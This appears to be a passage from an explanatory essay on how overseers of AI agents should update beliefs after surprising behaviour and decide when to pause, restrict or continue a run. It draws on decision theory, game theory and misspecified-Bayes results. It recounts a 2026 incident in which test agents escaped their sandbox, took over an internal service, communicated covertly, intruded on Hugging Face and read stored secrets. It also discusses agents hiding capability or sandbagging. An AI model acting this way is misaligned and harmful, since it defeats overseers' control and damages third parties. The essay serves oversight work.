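The fixed order can also give odd results further down the list. Dominiak and colleagues suppose that the coin has two edges, with probabilities of 7/8 and 1/8 under the second belief, and that it is reported to have landed either on the less likely edge or on a marked spot. The ordered list selects the edge, because the second belief comes before the third and does not rule out the report. Suppose Ortoleva's rule gives the second belief a second-order probability of 1/3 and the third 1/6. The products are 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/24 for the edge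 and 1/6 × 1 = 1/6 for the marked spots, so the rule selects the spots. Ortoleva's rule takes account of how well each belief predicted the report, which an overseer would usually want. With its threshold set to zero, the rule can reproduce any ordered list, but no ordered list can reproduce this choice.

A zero probability means that someone considered the event, but some events have no probability at all because nobody thought of them. Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, gives the example of a patient who may have disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The doctor calls to say that C has two variants, and that the tests rule out the second. The patient had not assigned a probability to either variant, so they cannot update in the ordinary way.

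Piermont proposes extending the old probabilities to the new possibilities without changing any of the old totals, then applying Bayes' rule. If the patient divides C's probability of 1/4 equally between the variants, ruling out the second leaves 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. How to divide C is a matter of judgement, but A must stay twice as probable as B because the news does not bear on either.

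Suppose the overseer has put the probability of a fault at 50 per cent and that of a capability at 50 per cent. An engineer then points out that agents can also get answers through a shared cache, which the overseer had never considered, and the logs show that this agent did not use it. If the overseer thinks the cache accounts for half of all such faults, the probability of a fault falls to 0.25/0.75, or one third. If it thinks the cache accounts for nine tenths of them, the probability falls to about 9 per cent. The size of the drop depends on the share of faults the overseer attributes to the cache, which it has to estimate after it has already set the probability of a fault at 50 per cent.

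Some discoveries do not fit inside any existing entry. For example, the overseer might learn that an unknown second agent was running on the same machine. This is compatible with chance, a fault and a capability, and the old probabilities do not specify how likely it would be under each. Piermont finds that in such cases the rule barely restricts the new beliefs, except that whatever had zero probability before must keep it. The overseer would therefore have to reconsider the whole case.

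### How game theorists read an impossible move

Game theorists have faced a similar problem since the 1970s. A theory of rational play implies that players will never make certain moves. But it must also specify what the other players should think if someone makes one, because their reactions affect whether the move was worth avoiding.

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, treats the unexpected move as a mistake. Each possible move has a small probability of happening by accident (a "tremble"), and a sound strategy should still work when these probabilities are tiny. On this reading, the other players learn nothing about the future from the slip. Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, connect this reading with backward induction, in which players reason from the end of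 the game and expect everyone to follow their plans from now on, whatever has happened so far.

Alternatively, the player may not be the type the others expected. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, describe a game in which the first player can either end the game at once or pass the move to a second player. There is a small probability ε that the payoffs are unusual, and only the first player knows whether they are. In the equilibrium they study, the first player ends the game if the payoffs are usual and passes if they are not. A second player who gets to move can therefore be certain that the payoffs are unusual, even if ε was one in a million. In Laskey's formula, P_in is zero in this case, so any doubt about the model, however small, becomes certainty that the model is wrong.

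If players can make mistakes, a surprising move doesn't necessarily mean that the payoffs are unusual. If players slip once in 1,000 moves and the payoffs are unusual once in 10,000 games, the move is about ten times as likely to be a slip as a result of unusual payoffs. The more likely explanation depends on which is rarer, and an overseer can measure how often an AI agent slips.

The unexpected move may also reveal something about the game itself. Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish players with private information only about their own payoffs from players who may also know more than the others about everyone's payoffs. In the second case, a surprising move can signal that all the players should change what they are doing. In *Is It Worth Surprising Your Prospective Employer?*, Battigalli has the observer ask, "What does Bob know that I don't?" An overseer should ask this about the agent.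 If the agent goes straight to an obscure directory, it may have seen something in the environment that the overseer has overlooked.

The remaining explanation is that the player made the move deliberately. In *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) describes forward induction as interpreting a rational player's past moves, whenever possible, as parts of an optimal overall plan. The observer asks which plan would make the move sensible and expects the player to continue with it. The choice of explanation can matter a great deal. Battigalli and De Vito note that in some games backward and forward induction lead to entirely different strategies.

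The three explanations predict different behavior. Suppose an agent fixing a bug copies a password file it does not need. If this was a slip, the agent is unlikely to do it again when the overseer reruns the step. If the agent is of a different type than the overseer assumed, it is likely to copy such files in other tasks too. If the copying was part of a plan, the agent is likely to try to use the password later. Slips may be the least common case, since Wang and colleagues found few of them when they had models repeat harmful decisions.

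Forward induction also applies to concealed capability. An agent that had been hiding its ability so that it could keep its permissions would have little reason to solve six hard tasks in front of a monitor, so an overseer who suspects concealment should ask what changed. The agent may have thought that no one was watching, or this batch may have rewarded success more than the earlier tests did. But agents do not always pursue stable goals, and an observer who looks hard enough can find a plan behind almost any mistake. The overseer should treat a suspected plan as a reason to check what the agent does next, not as an explanation.

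### When every explanation on the list is wrong

All these calculations compare the listed explanations only with each other. If none of them is accurate, Bayes' rule can fail to favor even the least inaccurate one. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) show this with a simple problem in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. A computer generates points on a graph. For about half of them, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is random noise around zero. The rest lie exactly at the origin. The task is to predict y from x, and the best answer is a flat line at zero.

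The candidate models are curves of increasing complexity, from a flat line to polynomials with 50 terms. All of them assume that the noise is equally strong everywhere, which is false because the points at the origin have none. After 100 points, the Bayesian average is a wiggly curve that predicts badly, even though the flat line has a substantial prior probability. In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments, the posterior moved towards ever more complex models as the data grew. When they left out the points at the origin, which look like the easiest to predict, the ordinary Bayesian method worked very well.

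Mixing wrong models causes the trouble. A blend of several can assign higher probabilities to the data than any single model on the list, and Bayes' rule favors the blend even if it is worse at predicting y, which is the task that matters here. This is consistent with the theorem that a posterior over a finite list normally settles on the closest entry, because the theorem's conditions can fail when the list is rich enough. Even with a single model of limited size, the Bayesian method needed far more data to recover than it would have needed with a correct model.

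The proposed repair is to learn more slowly. It raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with a method called SafeBayes, which tests how well each value predicts the next observation. In the example with the curves, this gave an η of about 0.4, and the predictions became very good. When the models were correct, SafeBayes did hardly any worse than the ordinary method.

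Applying a learning rate of 0.4 to the original table raises the posterior probability of chance from 0.0002 to 0.12 and that of the fault to 0.61, while the capability falls to 0.27. But there is no reason to expect a value that suited a curve-fitting problem to suit this one. SafeBayes needs a series of observations to learn from, and an overseer with one strange batch has only that batch. The discount is therefore best used as a warning about how much the figure of 0.0002 depends on the likelihoods being right.

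Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study another form of caution. Their learner moves only part of the way from its old belief to the Bayesian one, and takes smaller steps as observations accumulate. They prove that its predictions approach those of the best mixture of the listed models, whereas a Bayesian learner's predictions approach those of the best single model. In one of their examples, the three possible outcomes are equally likely, but each of three models underestimates the probability of a different one. An equal mixture of the models gives exactly the right probabilities.

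This could help a monitor that watches thousands of batches in which some successes come from leaks and others from skill. A Bayesian might become certain of one cause in that case. The approach is less suitable for a single surprise. If the overseer moved halfway towards the Bayesian posterior after the six solves, it would still give chance a probability of 45 per cent. A monitor can also make better predictions without identifying the cause.

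Often the most useful response is to find and correct the error in the list. In the example, the chance entry assumes that the tasks are independent. Suppose instead that they have a correlation of 0.3, with the same average success rate of 0.02. The probability of exactly six solves is then about 0.005 instead of 0.0000019. If the overseer changes only the chance entry in the table to this figure, luck has a posterior probability of 37 per cent, so the surprise no longer rules it out. The overseer can use its records of earlier batches to judge whether such a strong correlation is plausible.

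## Acting before the explanation is known

After six unexpected solves, an overseer may consider a fault and an unmeasured capability equally likely, and the tests that would distinguish them can take days. In the meantime, it has to decide whether to leave the agent running. That decision depends on how bad each possible mistake would be as well as how probable each explanation is, so the overseer can often make it long before it knows what happened.

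### When a pause is worth its cost

Weather forecasters have studied this kind of decision for decades. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, explain it with Aesop's fable. Running to help the shepherd boy costs the villagers C, whether or not there is a wolf. Staying at home when there is one costs them L. For an overseer, C is the cost of pausing the agent, and L is the loss that a pause would avert if the explanation is a serious one. If p is the probability of a serious explanation:

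expected cost of carrying on = p × L

expected cost of pausing = C

Pausing is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, so the overseer should pause when:

p > C / L

Roulston and Smith price an hour's work by six villagers at $60 and the loss of three sheep at $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the probability of a wolf is above 10 per cent.

Doctors use the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. For the overseer, H is C, and B is L − C because even a necessary pause does harm C. Substituting these gives C/L again.

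The threshold can be very low. Suppose the overseer has found a leaked answer file that probably explains the six solves, and now puts the probability of an unmeasured capability at 2 per cent. A day's pause would cost $50,000 in idle computers and staff time. As a rough guide to the possible loss, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes experts who estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate its models' intrusion into Hugging Face. With the lower estimate as L, the threshold is 1.25 per cent, so the overseer should pause, since carrying on has an expected cost of $80,000. With the higher estimate, the threshold is 0.33 per cent. Neither estimate includes the harm to Hugging Face.

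L covers only what a pause can still prevent. If the agent has already sent private data elsewhere, stopping it will not bring the data back. C can also be larger than it looks, for instance if the agent is halfway through moving a database.

An overseer may also find that p was already above C/L before anything surprising happened. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, shows that without useful forecasts, always taking precautions costs less on average than never taking them if the event's usual frequency exceeds C/L. If every batch carried a 2 per cent risk of this kind, the overseer should run every batch under tighter limits rather than wait for an alarm.

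### Why a pause can come before the diagnosis

When several explanations are possible, the overseer adds up the expected losses. The next table uses the probabilities from the earlier calculation, in which the fault and the capability were equally likely, and an assumed loss of $200,000 on worthless results if the fault goes unrepaired.

| Explanation | Probability | Loss a pause would avert | Expected loss |
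|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.0002 | $0 | $0 |
| Fault | 0.50 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Capability | 0.50 | $4,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

The total is $2.1 million, but each of the two losses alone exceeds the $50,000 cost of a pause. The overseer would pause whether it knew there was a fault or knew there was a capability, so finding out which is right cannot change the immediate decision. The diagnosis matters afterwards, when the overseer has to choose between repairing the tasks and restricting the agent. A pause also makes the diagnosis easier if the overseer preserves the sandbox.

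This doesn't work if the fault is harmless. If the suspected fault were a broken scorer on a test nobody relies on, leaving it alone might cost only $10,000. A pause would then be worthwhile only if there were at least a 1 per cent chance that the agent had the capability.

### OpenAI's alerts in the summer of 2026

OpenAI had to make several such decisions while running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit security weaknesses. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's August technical report describes what its staff saw and did.

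The first signs came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found instances of unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a systematic search for services that accept connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

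OpenAI does not give their reasons. Probing is less surprising in a security test than elsewhere, and knowing the source may have reassured them. But continuing the run relied on the agents' activity staying within the test environment, and tracing the activity to a test did not show how far the agents could get.

Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable, and an alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised account and other evidence that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. After further repairs, the security tests resumed on 7 July.

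OpenAI responded as if the problem were a fault in the environment and closing the known routes would be enough, even though agents that had taken over one version of the service might take over the next. Restarting in effect tested the repair, which failed quickly. Agents reached the public internet again on 8 July, and OpenAI did not notice for another 11 days.

The agents intruded on Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, still treating itself as a possible victim, asked Hugging Face as a customer whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

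At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, by which time agents had read 956 stored secrets. Responders had at first found nothing linking this activity to Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation.

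Some people at OpenAI had therefore known about the message board for over a month when Artifactory failed. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about it or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Had they known of the earlier observations, they would have seen the incident as the third sign in about six weeks that agents were getting round their limits, a pattern harder to blame on one faulty service. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that the monitoring systems failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

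Better communication might not have been enough. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times account in which two employees warned top executives about poor monitoring during tests, and the executives replied that testing had to move quickly.

Hindsight makes it easy to judge the responders unfairly. OpenAI itself writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it published the same day it writes "should have". To judge the 27 June decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts came to nothing. Suppose stopping a run cost $20,000 and a port sweep during a security test could lead to a $4 million loss. Stopping would then be worthwhile only if more than 0.5 per cent of such sweeps led to that loss. The advice to continue would have been reasonable if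 the figure were 1 in 500 (0.2 per cent), but not if it were 1 in 100.

The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. By then responders had confirmed that agents had taken over an internal service during a test, so the number of harmless port sweeps was no longer relevant. A longer pause to find out what else the agents could compromise would probably have been much less of a burden than the later investigation.

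### The case against stopping at every surprise

Pauses can cost money and delay research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the company's new security work. The company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Its expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

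Most pauses will also turn out to be unnecessary, even if the overseer estimates every probability correctly. Roulston and Smith point out that with a threshold of 10 per cent, up to 90 per cent of alarms can be false. With a threshold of 1.25 per cent, the maximum is almost 99 per cent.

The scope of a pause therefore matters. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, or about seven a day, out of tens of millions of trajectories. Many came from staff deliberately testing the monitor, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. If each alert had stopped every coding agent for half an hour, the agents would have been idle for more than three hours a day, whereas pausing only the agent concerned would have interrupted very little work.

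People may also stop responding to alarms that are usually false. Roulston and Smith model this by letting the share of warnings that people act on depend on w, the probability at which forecasters issue a warning. In the simplest version, that share equals w, so people ignore most warnings if the threshold is low. Suppose every forecast probability from 0 to 1 is equally common and acting costs almost nothing. The average loss that the warnings avert, as a share of L, is then:

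w × (1 − w²) / 2

Here w is the share of warnings that people act on, and (1 − w²)/2 is the expected loss when a warning is given. Their product is largest when w is 1/√3, or about 0.58. If users had acted on every warning, the best threshold would have been close to zero.

In a milder version, people act on 40 per cent of warnings when the threshold is 0.01 and on 79 per cent when it is 0.30. With C/L at 0.01, raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.30 cuts the average cost by about half. But the benefit can fall below 5 per cent when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. An overseer can avoid some of this problem by making pauses automatic, although people who keep losing work to them may ask for them to be switched off.

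Organisations that could not survive one very large loss have a reason to accept more false alarms. Stephenson simulates a hazard that occurs on 1 day in 30, where precautions cost a tenth of the loss they prevent. The average loss is lowest when the forecaster issues false warnings on 8 per cent of uneventful days, or about two a month, and catches just under half of the events. Losses in an unusually bad month are lowest when the rate is 23 per cent, or about seven false warnings a month, and the forecaster catches three quarters of the events.

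### Responses between carrying on and stopping

Doctors can often order another test instead of treating a patient or doing nothing. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes the usual model, with one probability threshold for testing and a higher one for treating without further tests. An overseer can also take intermediate steps, such as reading the trajectory, cutting off network access, requiring human approval for risky actions, or pausing one agent while the others continue.

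Suppose restricting the agent costs $5,000 and prevents 70 per cent of a $4 million loss, while pausing it costs $50,000 and prevents all of the loss. The table gives the expected total cost of each response, including any remaining loss.

| Probability of a serious explanation | Carry on | Restrict | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $4,000 | $6,200 | $50,000 |
| 2% | $80,000 | $29,000 | $50,000 |
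| 10% | $400,000 | $125,000 | $50,000 |

Restricting the agent gives the lowest expected loss when the chance is between about 0.2 and 3.75 per cent. The 2 per cent chance that justified a pause earlier now justifies only a restriction, because restricting the agent averts most of the loss with less disruption than pausing it.

But the estimate of 70 per cent is questionable when the overseer has just discovered that it may not know what the agent can do. OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July were also restrictions, and they failed within days. If the restriction averted only 30 per cent of the loss, its expected cost at a probability of 2 per cent would be $61,000, and a pause would again be better.

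OpenAI has since introduced a graded system. Detectors that need little computing power check the model's internal activity continuously and pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

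The new rule requires on-call staff to show that a serious alert is false before they let a run continue. On 27 June, the run continued because they saw no need to stop it. If the 19 July alert had immediately paged the teams under this rule, they would have had to pause the runs by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. OpenAI is also building tools to stop particular types of agent or task, and to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page. It plans to specify who can order a pause and who can approve a restart.

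Restarts can also be gradual. After the incident, OpenAI restored a limited way for models to run code and then reviewed each kind of work separately. An overseer can use the same threshold to decide when to resume. Suppose it paused the agent when the probability that the agent had a capability was 50 per cent, then repaired the suspected fault and set 20 fresh tasks. If the agent solves none of them, the probability falls to 0.12 per cent, below the threshold of 1.25 per cent. But with the earlier allowance for deliberate failure, it would still be about 12 per cent, and the agent should stay paused until the overseer has better evidence. Setting the restart conditions before the test makes it harder for an impatient team to relax them.

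### Revising the monitor's model

Once the tests have identified a cause, the overseer should change only the part of the monitor's model that was wrong. If the agent really has the ability, the overseer should raise the agent's estimated ability, θ, and re-examine other agents built on the same language model. If the answers leaked, the overseer should repair the tasks and leave θ unchanged. If all six solves depended on one discovery, the overseer should drop the assumption that they were independent.

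Changing the wrong part of the model can cause new errors. Suppose the overseer raised θ to account for six leaked answers. The forecast success rate on somewhat easier tasks would rise from 10 per cent to about 70 per cent, and when the agent kept solving only 10 per cent of them, it might appear to be sandbagging.

The overseer then needs to check the revised model on data not used for the revision, since a success rate of 0.3 is bound to fit the six solves it came from. OpenAI had a similar difficulty with another internal model, which had got round its sandbox. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, added safeguards and then restored access. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* recounts that the company checked its new monitor by replaying situations in which the model had already misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of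 the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This is good evidence that the monitor can recognise those failures, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of failure.

OpenAI also believes its current monitoring would have caught the activity behind the Hugging Face intrusion more than a day before the breach. But it had improved its monitors using what it learned from that incident, so this may not be an independent test either. A fairer check would be to build a monitor using only the events of May and June and see whether it caught those of July.

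Earlier conclusions may need revision too. Suppose an overseer dismissed an alert because the estimated probability of a dangerous capability was 1 per cent, based on a prior of 1 in 1,000. If later tests show that the prior should have been 1 in 10, the same evidence implies a probability of about 53 per cent. To find such cases, the overseer needs a record of which version of the monitor's model each decision relied on. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs after the incident and found that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

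Adding an exception for each surprise may not improve the overseer's forecasts. If the overseer kept the forecast of 0.02 for every task except the six that the agent solved, the revised model would fit the past perfectly but be no better at forecasting the next batch. An exception that silences an alarm is worse. If the on-call staff had responded to the 27 June alert by telling the monitor to ignore port sweeps during security tests, they would have made the next warning less likely.

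Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of OpenAI's repairs to the other model, arguing that they mostly catch attempts to get round restrictions without removing the model's tendency to make them. The early July repairs to Artifactory similarly closed particular routes but left in place the wider assumption that the service would contain the agents. OpenAI's newer design is instead built on the assumption that any single service or machine could be compromised, and adds separate barriers around it.

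An exception is sometimes right, because some faults are isolated. The overseer can check whether a fault is isolated by counting later surprises. If p-values below 0.01 appear in 5 per cent of new batches instead of 1 per cent or fewer, and still do after the overseer adds several more exceptions, the exceptions have been handling the effects of an error it has not found.
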